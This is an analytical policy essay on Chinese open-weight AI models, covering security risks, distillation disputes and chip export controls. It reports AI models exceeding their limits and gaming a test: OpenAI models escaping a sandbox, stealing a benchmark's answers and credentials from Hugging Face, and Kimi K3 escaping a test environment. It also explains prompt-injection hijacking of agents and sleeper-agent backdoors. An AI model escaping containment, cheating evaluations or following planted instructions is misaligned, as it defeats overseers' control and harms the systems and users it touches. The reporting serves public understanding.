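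Anthropic could see the requests on its own systems and had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards, so its claim that someone used Claude for these intrusions is fairly safe to believe. Chinese state sponsorship and the 80 to 90% figure remain assertions. The case is also weak evidence about the danger of Chinese models, since the hackers chose an American one. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, but it let Anthropic notice the hackers and ban their accounts. Moonshot could not detect or ban someone who runs Kimi on their own computers.

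### Where the data goes

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, alleged that data from Americans who use DeepSeek's own service reaches China through infrastructure connected to a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Running the weights locally avoids this risk. European Union agencies were testing Chinese models on secure infrastructure in October 2026, but *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) pointed out that the agencies would still need to control what the models could access.

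### Hijacking

Many businesses use models as agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email and running software. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords.

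By July 2026 a Chinese model had done much better at resisting hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system that keeps trying new attacks until one works. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights and tested the American models with their developers' extra protections switched on. This matches the choice a startup faces, because anyone who runs downloaded weights has to add their own protections, though the comparison may seem unfair to Z.ai. CAISI has demonstrated the weakness in DeepSeek's 2025 models, at least in simulation, but not every Chinese model necessarily shares it.

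### Insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike reported a more unusual problem in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. With a neutral description, 19% of the answers contained security flaws. According to Lawfare, the figure for a Western open model in the same study was 16%. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%.

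That is an increase of about 43%, which CrowdStrike described as "almost 50%". The customer's location had nothing to do with the programming. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the task in detail. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, with no outside filter, so R1 must have learned to refuse in training.

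Some of CrowdStrike's results could be due to chance, because it tested 121 combinations of customer and place, and about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong are unlikely to have all stood out by chance. Another AI model graded the code, and its grades matched a human expert's on 91% of a sample of only 85 answers. R1 also dates from January 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models.

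CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to sabotage anyone. The company considered it more likely that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's political line had led the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its work in general. It called this only a possible explanation. A Tibetan organisation that used the code would be exposed whether or not DeepSeek intended harm.

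### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only after a particular trigger, such as a date or an odd phrase. Neither CrowdStrike nor CAISI reported finding one in a Chinese model. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss. American models may do so too, and this possibility is not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor.

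Researchers have shown that AI models can contain backdoors. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. When the researchers trained the models specifically to stop misbehaving, some learned to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hid the behaviour better.

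Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a trigger that the testers don't know. If the trigger is any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about three million years. People who have the weights can also examine the model's internal workings, which is an advantage of open models. Anthropic researchers later detected the sleeper agents quite reliably with a simple check of this kind, but they had built those models themselves, and a hostile developer might hide a backdoor better. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some simpler kinds of model a developer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find, even if the tester has the weights.

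A deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model is therefore plausible, but any claim that one exists today is unproven. Huang is right that outside researchers can inspect open models, but an inspection that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe.

Buyers may also not know which model they are using. Developers often adapt a Chinese model and rename it, and Cisco research found that a country-of-origin label can hide this (Townsend, 2026, *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*). Anything the original model learned may survive in the new one, including the insecure behavior CrowdStrike found. In CrowdStrike's tests, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed even stronger biases than R1.

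### Censorship

Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and testers have measured the effect. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. Later that year, CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions. Its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

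CAISI has demonstrated censorship, but how much it matters depends on who uses the model and for what. A Californian startup that writes code in English would rarely notice it, while a newspaper that uses Kimi to summarise Chinese-language reports about Tibet could mislead its readers. Censored answers could plausibly change people's political views, but CAISI measured only what the models wrote.

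Censorship and propaganda in Chinese models have since become harder for outsiders to track. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on the subject (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study it and publish evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the administration some discretion. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 supports the complaint, since it has no section on censorship, though it covers abilities, hijacking and safeguards.

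Khanna connected the missing results to turmoil at CAISI. Its leader lost the job in April after four days, and the next director resigned in July after three months. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some of its assessments, and asked Lutnick to explain why. Either a lack of staff or a wish to avoid offending Beijing could explain the missing results, and the letter doesn't establish which did.

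### Misuse by other people

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attacks on software or break into simulated networks. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks, without saying the purpose was criminal, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

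*Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu translated, gives DeepSeek-R1's score on a virology test as 38.6%, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Biological misuse is plausible, but these tests don't demonstrate it. Making a weapon takes much more than answering written questions well, including materials, equipment and practical skill.

Better safeguards would help only against casual misuse, because users can remove them from any open-weight model, Chinese or American. The House committee chairmen said removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. UK AISI called the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

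Over several days in late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committee chairmen, the hackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, this is the clearest case so far of real damage done with a Chinese model. It is less clear how much DeepSeek helped, because skilled hackers might have succeeded with another model or with none.

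Chinese models can also cause trouble without a malicious user. Khanna's letter described a researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet. OpenAI's models had done the same in July, with more serious consequences.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reports that an AI agent broke into the company's systems. The agent uploaded a dataset containing malicious code, which ran when Hugging Face's software processed it. The agent then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

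Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their safeguards reduced, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that kept them off the internet and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and stole them from its database.

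Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The closed models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the passwords in the log never left its systems, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, noted that a Chinese model had helped an American company defend itself against an American one.

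This shows that defenders sometimes need a capable model that nobody else can switch off. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reason to publicize this, but it also wrote that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work.

It is less certain that the model had to be Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were also free to download, and Hugging Face did not report trying them. But CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released that June. Without it, Hugging Face would probably have had to use a weaker model or wait for the developer of a closed model to lift its restrictions.

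## Copying a model by training on its answers

American developers also accuse Chinese developers of harming them directly by training models on answers taken from Claude, GPT and Gemini. This technique, called distillation, is older than the dispute, and most AI developers use it in some form. They disagree about whose models a company may distill and how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models.

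### How distillation works

A developer first writes a large set of questions or tasks, often many that use the same skill, such as fixing software. It sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. Finally, it trains a weaker model, called the student, to produce the remaining answers.

The name comes from a stricter method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. In the 2015 method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities by making this quantity as small as possible:

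L = −Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v)

Here pₜ(v) is the teacher's probability for token v at position t, and qₜ(v) is the student's. L is lowest when the two models assign the same probabilities at every position. If a sentence begins "The train was", and the teacher gives 60% to "late", 30% to "full" and 10% to "cancelled", the student learns all three probabilities from this one example.

Customers of a closed model usually receive only text, so they cannot use the 2015 method, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* If the teacher writes "late", the student is trained toward a probability of 1 for "late" and 0 for everything else. The formula then simplifies to −Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ), where yₜ is the token the teacher wrote. Developers use the same formula to train a model on any text. The student would need many similar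 sentences to learn that trains are also often full, but it can learn from any model whose answers its developer can obtain.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training a student model, because the answer to a hard maths problem may be a single number that doesn't show how to solve the next one. Developers of closed models therefore often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. The teacher model can also grade the student's work, write practice tasks and clean existing data. Lambert considers most distillation fairly harmless processing of this kind.

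### Why it is cheap and common

Suppose a model solves a difficult programming task once in 1,000 attempts. A developer training it by trial and error has to run about 1,000 attempts to get one correct solution for the model to learn from. A stronger teacher model that solves the task half the time produces a correct solution in about two attempts. Training on the teacher's answers also lets the developer skip most of the experiments, including the failed ones, that went into building the teacher.

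Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A company that cannot buy enough chips can pay one that has them to generate its training text. The shortcut also attracts small American developers. Lambert's team used millions of hours of processor time to generate text for Olmo 3, an American open model.

Anthropic acknowledges that large developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model, however, usually violates the competitor's terms of service. According to Lambert, academics and open-model developers in the US worried about those terms in 2022 and 2023, but relaxed when no company took action against smaller developers.

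### The accusations

In a February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had collected its models' outputs and disguised their access. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the three companies.

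Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Its counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek were much higher than in February, and it accused Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime for the first time.

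| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | — | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | — | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
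| MiniMax | 13 million | No count; accused of running a reseller through a shell company | — |
| SenseTime | — | No count; accused of buying transcripts from resellers | — |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, though better detection may explain part of the increase. The companies generally got access through resellers, which opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment details.

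Not every exchange became training data. Z.ai used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and added at least some of the replies to its training data.

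If this is right, some people who thought they were using Kimi were using Claude. A tester who used Moonshot's own service could in principle have tested Claude by mistake, though one who ran the downloaded weights could not have. The relayed requests also gave an American company Chinese secrets, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military.

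### The charge about Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, made the most specific accusation on 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable's answers to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this and of obtaining banned Nvidia chips.

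The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about Fable on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which described the amount of Fable 5 data only as "significant". Anthropic's September report supports the general accusation against Moonshot, but its account of Moonshot's campaign names the older Opus models and doesn't mention Fable. Kratsios may have had information from intelligence agencies or unpublished Anthropic data, but outsiders can't tell.

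The agencies also made at least one mistake about DeepSeek. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, after that period and seven months after R1 came out. The agencies also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot had distilled, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use and modify. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest someone compiled the lists carelessly.

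Chinese developers almost certainly collected answers from American models on a large scale and against the rules. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported such activity. Anthropic's account is detailed, but it depends on records that only Anthropic can see, and the agencies may have relied partly on what the companies told them. None of this shows how much the answers improved any Chinese model.

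### Beijing's replies

The Chinese government has responded on the companies' behalf. Its embassy in Washington dismissed a White House accusation in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

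China's Commerce Ministry made a more detailed case in its July statement, which CSET translated. It complained that American officials ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones, presumably meaning that Chinese developers had too little time to copy the American ones. That argument is weak if MiniMax really could switch to a new Claude model within a day.

The ministry also wrote that "many U.S. AI companies have distilled from China's models", but named none. Even if they have, the two cases may differ legally, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

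### Anthropic's defences

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. The figure refers to tokens of reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller.

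To make Claude harder to copy, Anthropic shows customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. Automated filters block suspicious requests, and accounts that keep sending them face tighter limits. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

Anthropic tested how much more a model learns from Claude's hidden reasoning than from summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by 许, reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point difference is large, exceeding the seven-point gap CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. But it shows only how much better full reasoning is than summaries,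 and a student model can still learn a lot from the summaries.

These measures cost Anthropic money because distillers are paying customers. The company said it had turned away "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens. The measures also forced some developers to change their software, and the filters block some legitimate requests, which Anthropic puts below 0.1%. It now charges for blocked requests, including the legitimate ones.

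Distillers can also switch to a competitor's model. According to Anthropic, Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defences, which would make Anthropic's own defences more effective and place the same burden on its rivals.

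### How much of China's progress it explains

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The three agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese developers' work. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can put a lot of effort into collecting data that turns out to help only a little.

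Amodei's explanation also helps him defend export controls. Anthropic argued in February that much of China's rapid progress depends on American models, so observers are wrong to conclude from it that the controls have failed. This could well be true, but the theory is convenient for Anthropic, just as the opposite theory is convenient for Nvidia.

Lambert agreed in February that Anthropic had reason for concern, but he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' later training or that anyone could easily express its effect in months of lag. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. At $10 per million tokens, the August list price for output from Claude Sonnet 5, that much text would cost $1.5 million to $4 million. Anthropic's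 larger models cost more, but the agencies said Chinese companies saved money by sharing subscriptions.

Lambert's main argument is that another model's answers can't replace the attempts a model makes at tasks during reinforcement learning, when it learns from its own successes and failures. Developers now need a great deal of reinforcement learning to train the best models, and generating the attempts takes most of the compute. He judged from the Chinese companies' published research that they were excellent at reinforcement learning. He also pointed out that using another model's answers well is itself a research problem, since training on them sometimes makes a model worse.

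The September figures weaken part of his case. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times the number he had called negligible. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the 190 million exchanges would total 1.9 to 4.8 trillion tokens. But his point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on those numbers. Moonshot also can't learn from Claude's answers how to design a model with 896 specialised sub-networks or how to run it efficiently.

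Amodei's claim that distillation cannot produce an equal or better model is doubtful too. Lambert noted that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributed this largely to distillation from Opus. A model can also combine what it learns from several others and then keep improving by practising.

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each matched Claude Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, but Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos by September. If Anthropic missed none, the Chinese developers reached that level by training on other models' answers, through their own training work, or both. Z.ai allegedly copied hacking skills from another American model before it released GLM-5.3.

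A controlled experiment would most clearly show how much Chinese models gain from training on American models' answers. A developer would train two copies of the same model with the same compute and include those answers in only one copy's data. Chinese companies could do this with their own models but have little reason to publish the result. American researchers could get fairly close by starting from an open-weight model that has had only its initial training. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation could bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. That shows how much the data could help a model trained on it, but not how far Moonshot or Alibaba would have got without it.

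Anthropic's new defences offer another way to test the two accounts. If the defences work and other American developers copy them, Amodei's account implies that Chinese models trained from late 2026 onwards will fall further behind, while Lambert's implies a much smaller change. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after Anthropic's October report, which is too soon to show the effect, because Moonshot must have collected most of the training data earlier. Stored answers, leaks through other companies and changes in China's chip supply could all make the result harder to interpret.

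### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer calls Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft, according to Axios. That description doesn't fit easily with existing law. US copyright protects works by human authors, so a developer would struggle to claim it for text its model wrote. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps confidential. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to customers, so they probably don't qualify, although the reasoning it hides might. AI companies also have reason to be wary of a broad rule against learning from other people's text, since they trained their own models on a lot of it.

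A breach of contract claim fits better, because the companies' terms forbid using their models to build competing ones. But a lawsuit may achieve little against a company in China that used false names and never openly agreed to the terms. Using stolen cards and identities is already a crime, whatever the fraudsters do with the answers.

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection. Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. A company could in effect change who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. The critics would limit the bill to cases that combine deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction.

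The bill would also create a public list of offenders, and the critics worry that the government would rely on AI companies' accusations without checking them independently. They want a public summary of the evidence for each listing, along with protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes would do little to weaken the bill. A narrower definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which involved both fraud and systematic extraction, and published evidence might have exposed the mistake about GPT-5 and R1.

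*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) calls on Congress to pass the bill and on the government to put the accused companies on the Entity List. Hansen argues this would give American developers more time to make their models safe. A listing might not stop distillation, because those companies already use false accounts to get around restrictions on Claude. Lambert thinks fully blocking distillation is almost impossible and limits on chips would have much more effect.

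David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has suggested that companies' own defences could reduce the need for government intervention, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). The administration has so far mostly followed that course. In July it accused Moonshot of copying but still defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its formal measures have mainly been warnings and advice.

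| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Calls for the government and companies to share information about distillation | Issued 23 April 2026 |
| State Department cable | Warns other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Sent after the memorandum |
| Joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Recommends detection, information-sharing and altered answers for suspected distillers | Issued 8 September 2026; not binding |
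| H.R. 8283 | Creates a public list of offenders and a basis for sanctions | Passed in committee; not law by mid-November 2026 |
| Bipartisan bill on federal guidance | Has the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks | Proposed in October 2026 |
| Entity List action over distillation | Requires licences for US exports to the accused companies | None by mid-October 2026 |

A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described the April memorandum as an escalation of American technology controls, though the memorandum was mainly a request for cooperation. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* covered the cable, and *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) covered the October proposal.

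The agencies suggested that developers "subtly" change their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An ordinary customer suspected by mistake could then receive deliberately worse code and may never find out, whereas a customer whom Anthropic blocks by mistake at least knows about it and can complain.

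## Whether withholding chips slows Chinese AI

The US has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese models have improved greatly since then. Amodei concludes that the controls need tightening, while Huang concludes that they have backfired.

### The compute argument

Amodei argues that models become more capable as developers use more compute, and that China makes too few advanced chips to match American compute. If both are true, Chinese developers cannot overtake American ones without American chips. In the July post that Anthropic published, he based the link between compute and capability on "the scaling laws", researchers' findings that a model gets predictably better at predicting text as developers add parameters, training text and compute.

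A common approximation gives the compute needed to train a model:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (its active parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

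Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁵, operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in practice, does about 10²¹ operations in a month, so the developer needs about 17,000 such chips to finish in a month.

That is not many chips for a country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026. Chip controls therefore can't stop the Chinese state from secretly training a model of this size for its army. Amodei argues only that the controls can stop it from training a better model than America's, and doing that could take far more compute. A model with ten times as many active parameters, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times as many operations.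 Training it in a month would take 1.7 million H100s, about twice Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Developers also need chips for experiments. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about two months, but it said its published cost excluded earlier research and trial runs. Serving users takes still more chips. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so serving the 100-billion-parameter model's customers would take as much compute as training it did after 90 trillion tokens. Nine thousand startups each using 10 billion tokens a month would reach that total in one month.

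A chip shortage should leave a developer far behind, even though extra compute brings diminishing returns. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that ten times the compute reduced a model's prediction error by only about 11%. But if the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, close to their recent pace, a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would trail by about 20 months. Testers have measured Chinese models' lag at about two to eight months. Chinese developers must therefore have made up for missing chips in other ways, such as distillation or more efficient training, or had more chips than the controls were supposed to allow.

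### Nvidia's counter-argument

Huang argues that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, deprive American companies of customers and influence, and fail to stop Chinese progress. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that he complained on an earnings call in 2025 that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed" to American industry. He also said that shielding Chinese chipmakers "only strengthens them abroad". He made much the same case to two House committees on 1 December 2026, writing that the US could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

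The point about influence concerns technical standards. Developers write software for a particular company's chips, and moving it to another company's chips takes work. Chinese developers will probably keep depending on American technology if they keep using Nvidia's chips. If they have to write for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gets better software, which could help it sell chips in other countries too.

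Huang has changed his account of smuggling much more than his argument about sales. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips to China (Grunewald, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). In June 2026 he told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips were a dead end (Stan, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement that smuggled chips had reached China. In his written testimony he added that no company could stop smuggling on its own (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

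Huang accepts some limits on sales. He testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Under questioning, he defended selling older generations of chips abroad if the US government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Insisting that America should have the most chips makes little sense unless the number matters, so Huang seems to accept part of Amodei's argument. His complaint about the lost market is also hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that China already has the compute it needs.

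Nvidia's position has changed more than Huang's. In November 2026, during the 11 days between his resignation and his return, the company announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and some other chips to China, although the US government had approved the sales.

### How many chips China makes

Researchers usually compare chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. This method leaves out memory and software, so it only roughly measures how useful a chip is.

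Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output will have the computing power of 23 million H100s, and Huawei's will have less than 4% of that. Allowing for Epoch AI's margin of error, the figure is at most 6%. This comparison is an imperfect measure of the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells around the world and other companies also design AI chips, including Google in the US and Cambricon in China. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void*.

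Huawei's main problem is memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Those firms had built up more than 10 million stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

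Processors are less of a constraint than they were. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors, would have enough capacity by the end of 2025. But SMIC still gets fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. Turning a wafer into a finished Huawei chip also takes about eight months, compared with three months at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

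Huawei's chips are several years behind Nvidia's. Its Ascend 950 does about half as many operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. At the same efficiency, the model in the example would need about 35,000 Ascend 950s instead of 17,000 H100s. In practice it would probably need more, because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

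Huawei is more competitive at running finished models than at training them, because running them often depends more on how quickly a chip can read its memory. At the price Epoch AI estimates, the best version of Huawei's Ascend 950 may read as much data per second per dollar as Nvidia's B300. Chinese developers could therefore serve customers with Huawei's chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. National totals of computing power would then understate how much they have for training new models.

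Huawei also keeps bringing its launch dates forward. In September 2026 it said it would release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that the training version would arrive three quarters early, but that Huawei admitted it could not meet demand. An earlier launch doesn't help much if Huawei lacks the memory to build the chips.

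Supporters of the controls can exaggerate too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia makes nearly 200 times as much as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. But if chips with other memory are included, Nvidia's output is only about 25 times what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Still, even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 will be no more than 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Amodei's premise that China makes too few chips is well supported for the rest of the decade.

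### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Huang is right that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware put Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for the year at $12 billion and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the domestic market, according to its article *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei can invest its chip revenue, and its engineers can fix the software faults that new customers find.

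In the short run, however, more customers won't help Huawei make more chips. It already has more orders than it can fill, and a ban on further Nvidia sales would not give it any more memory. US restrictions on Nvidia's chips increase demand for Huawei's, but US controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment directly limit how many Huawei can make.

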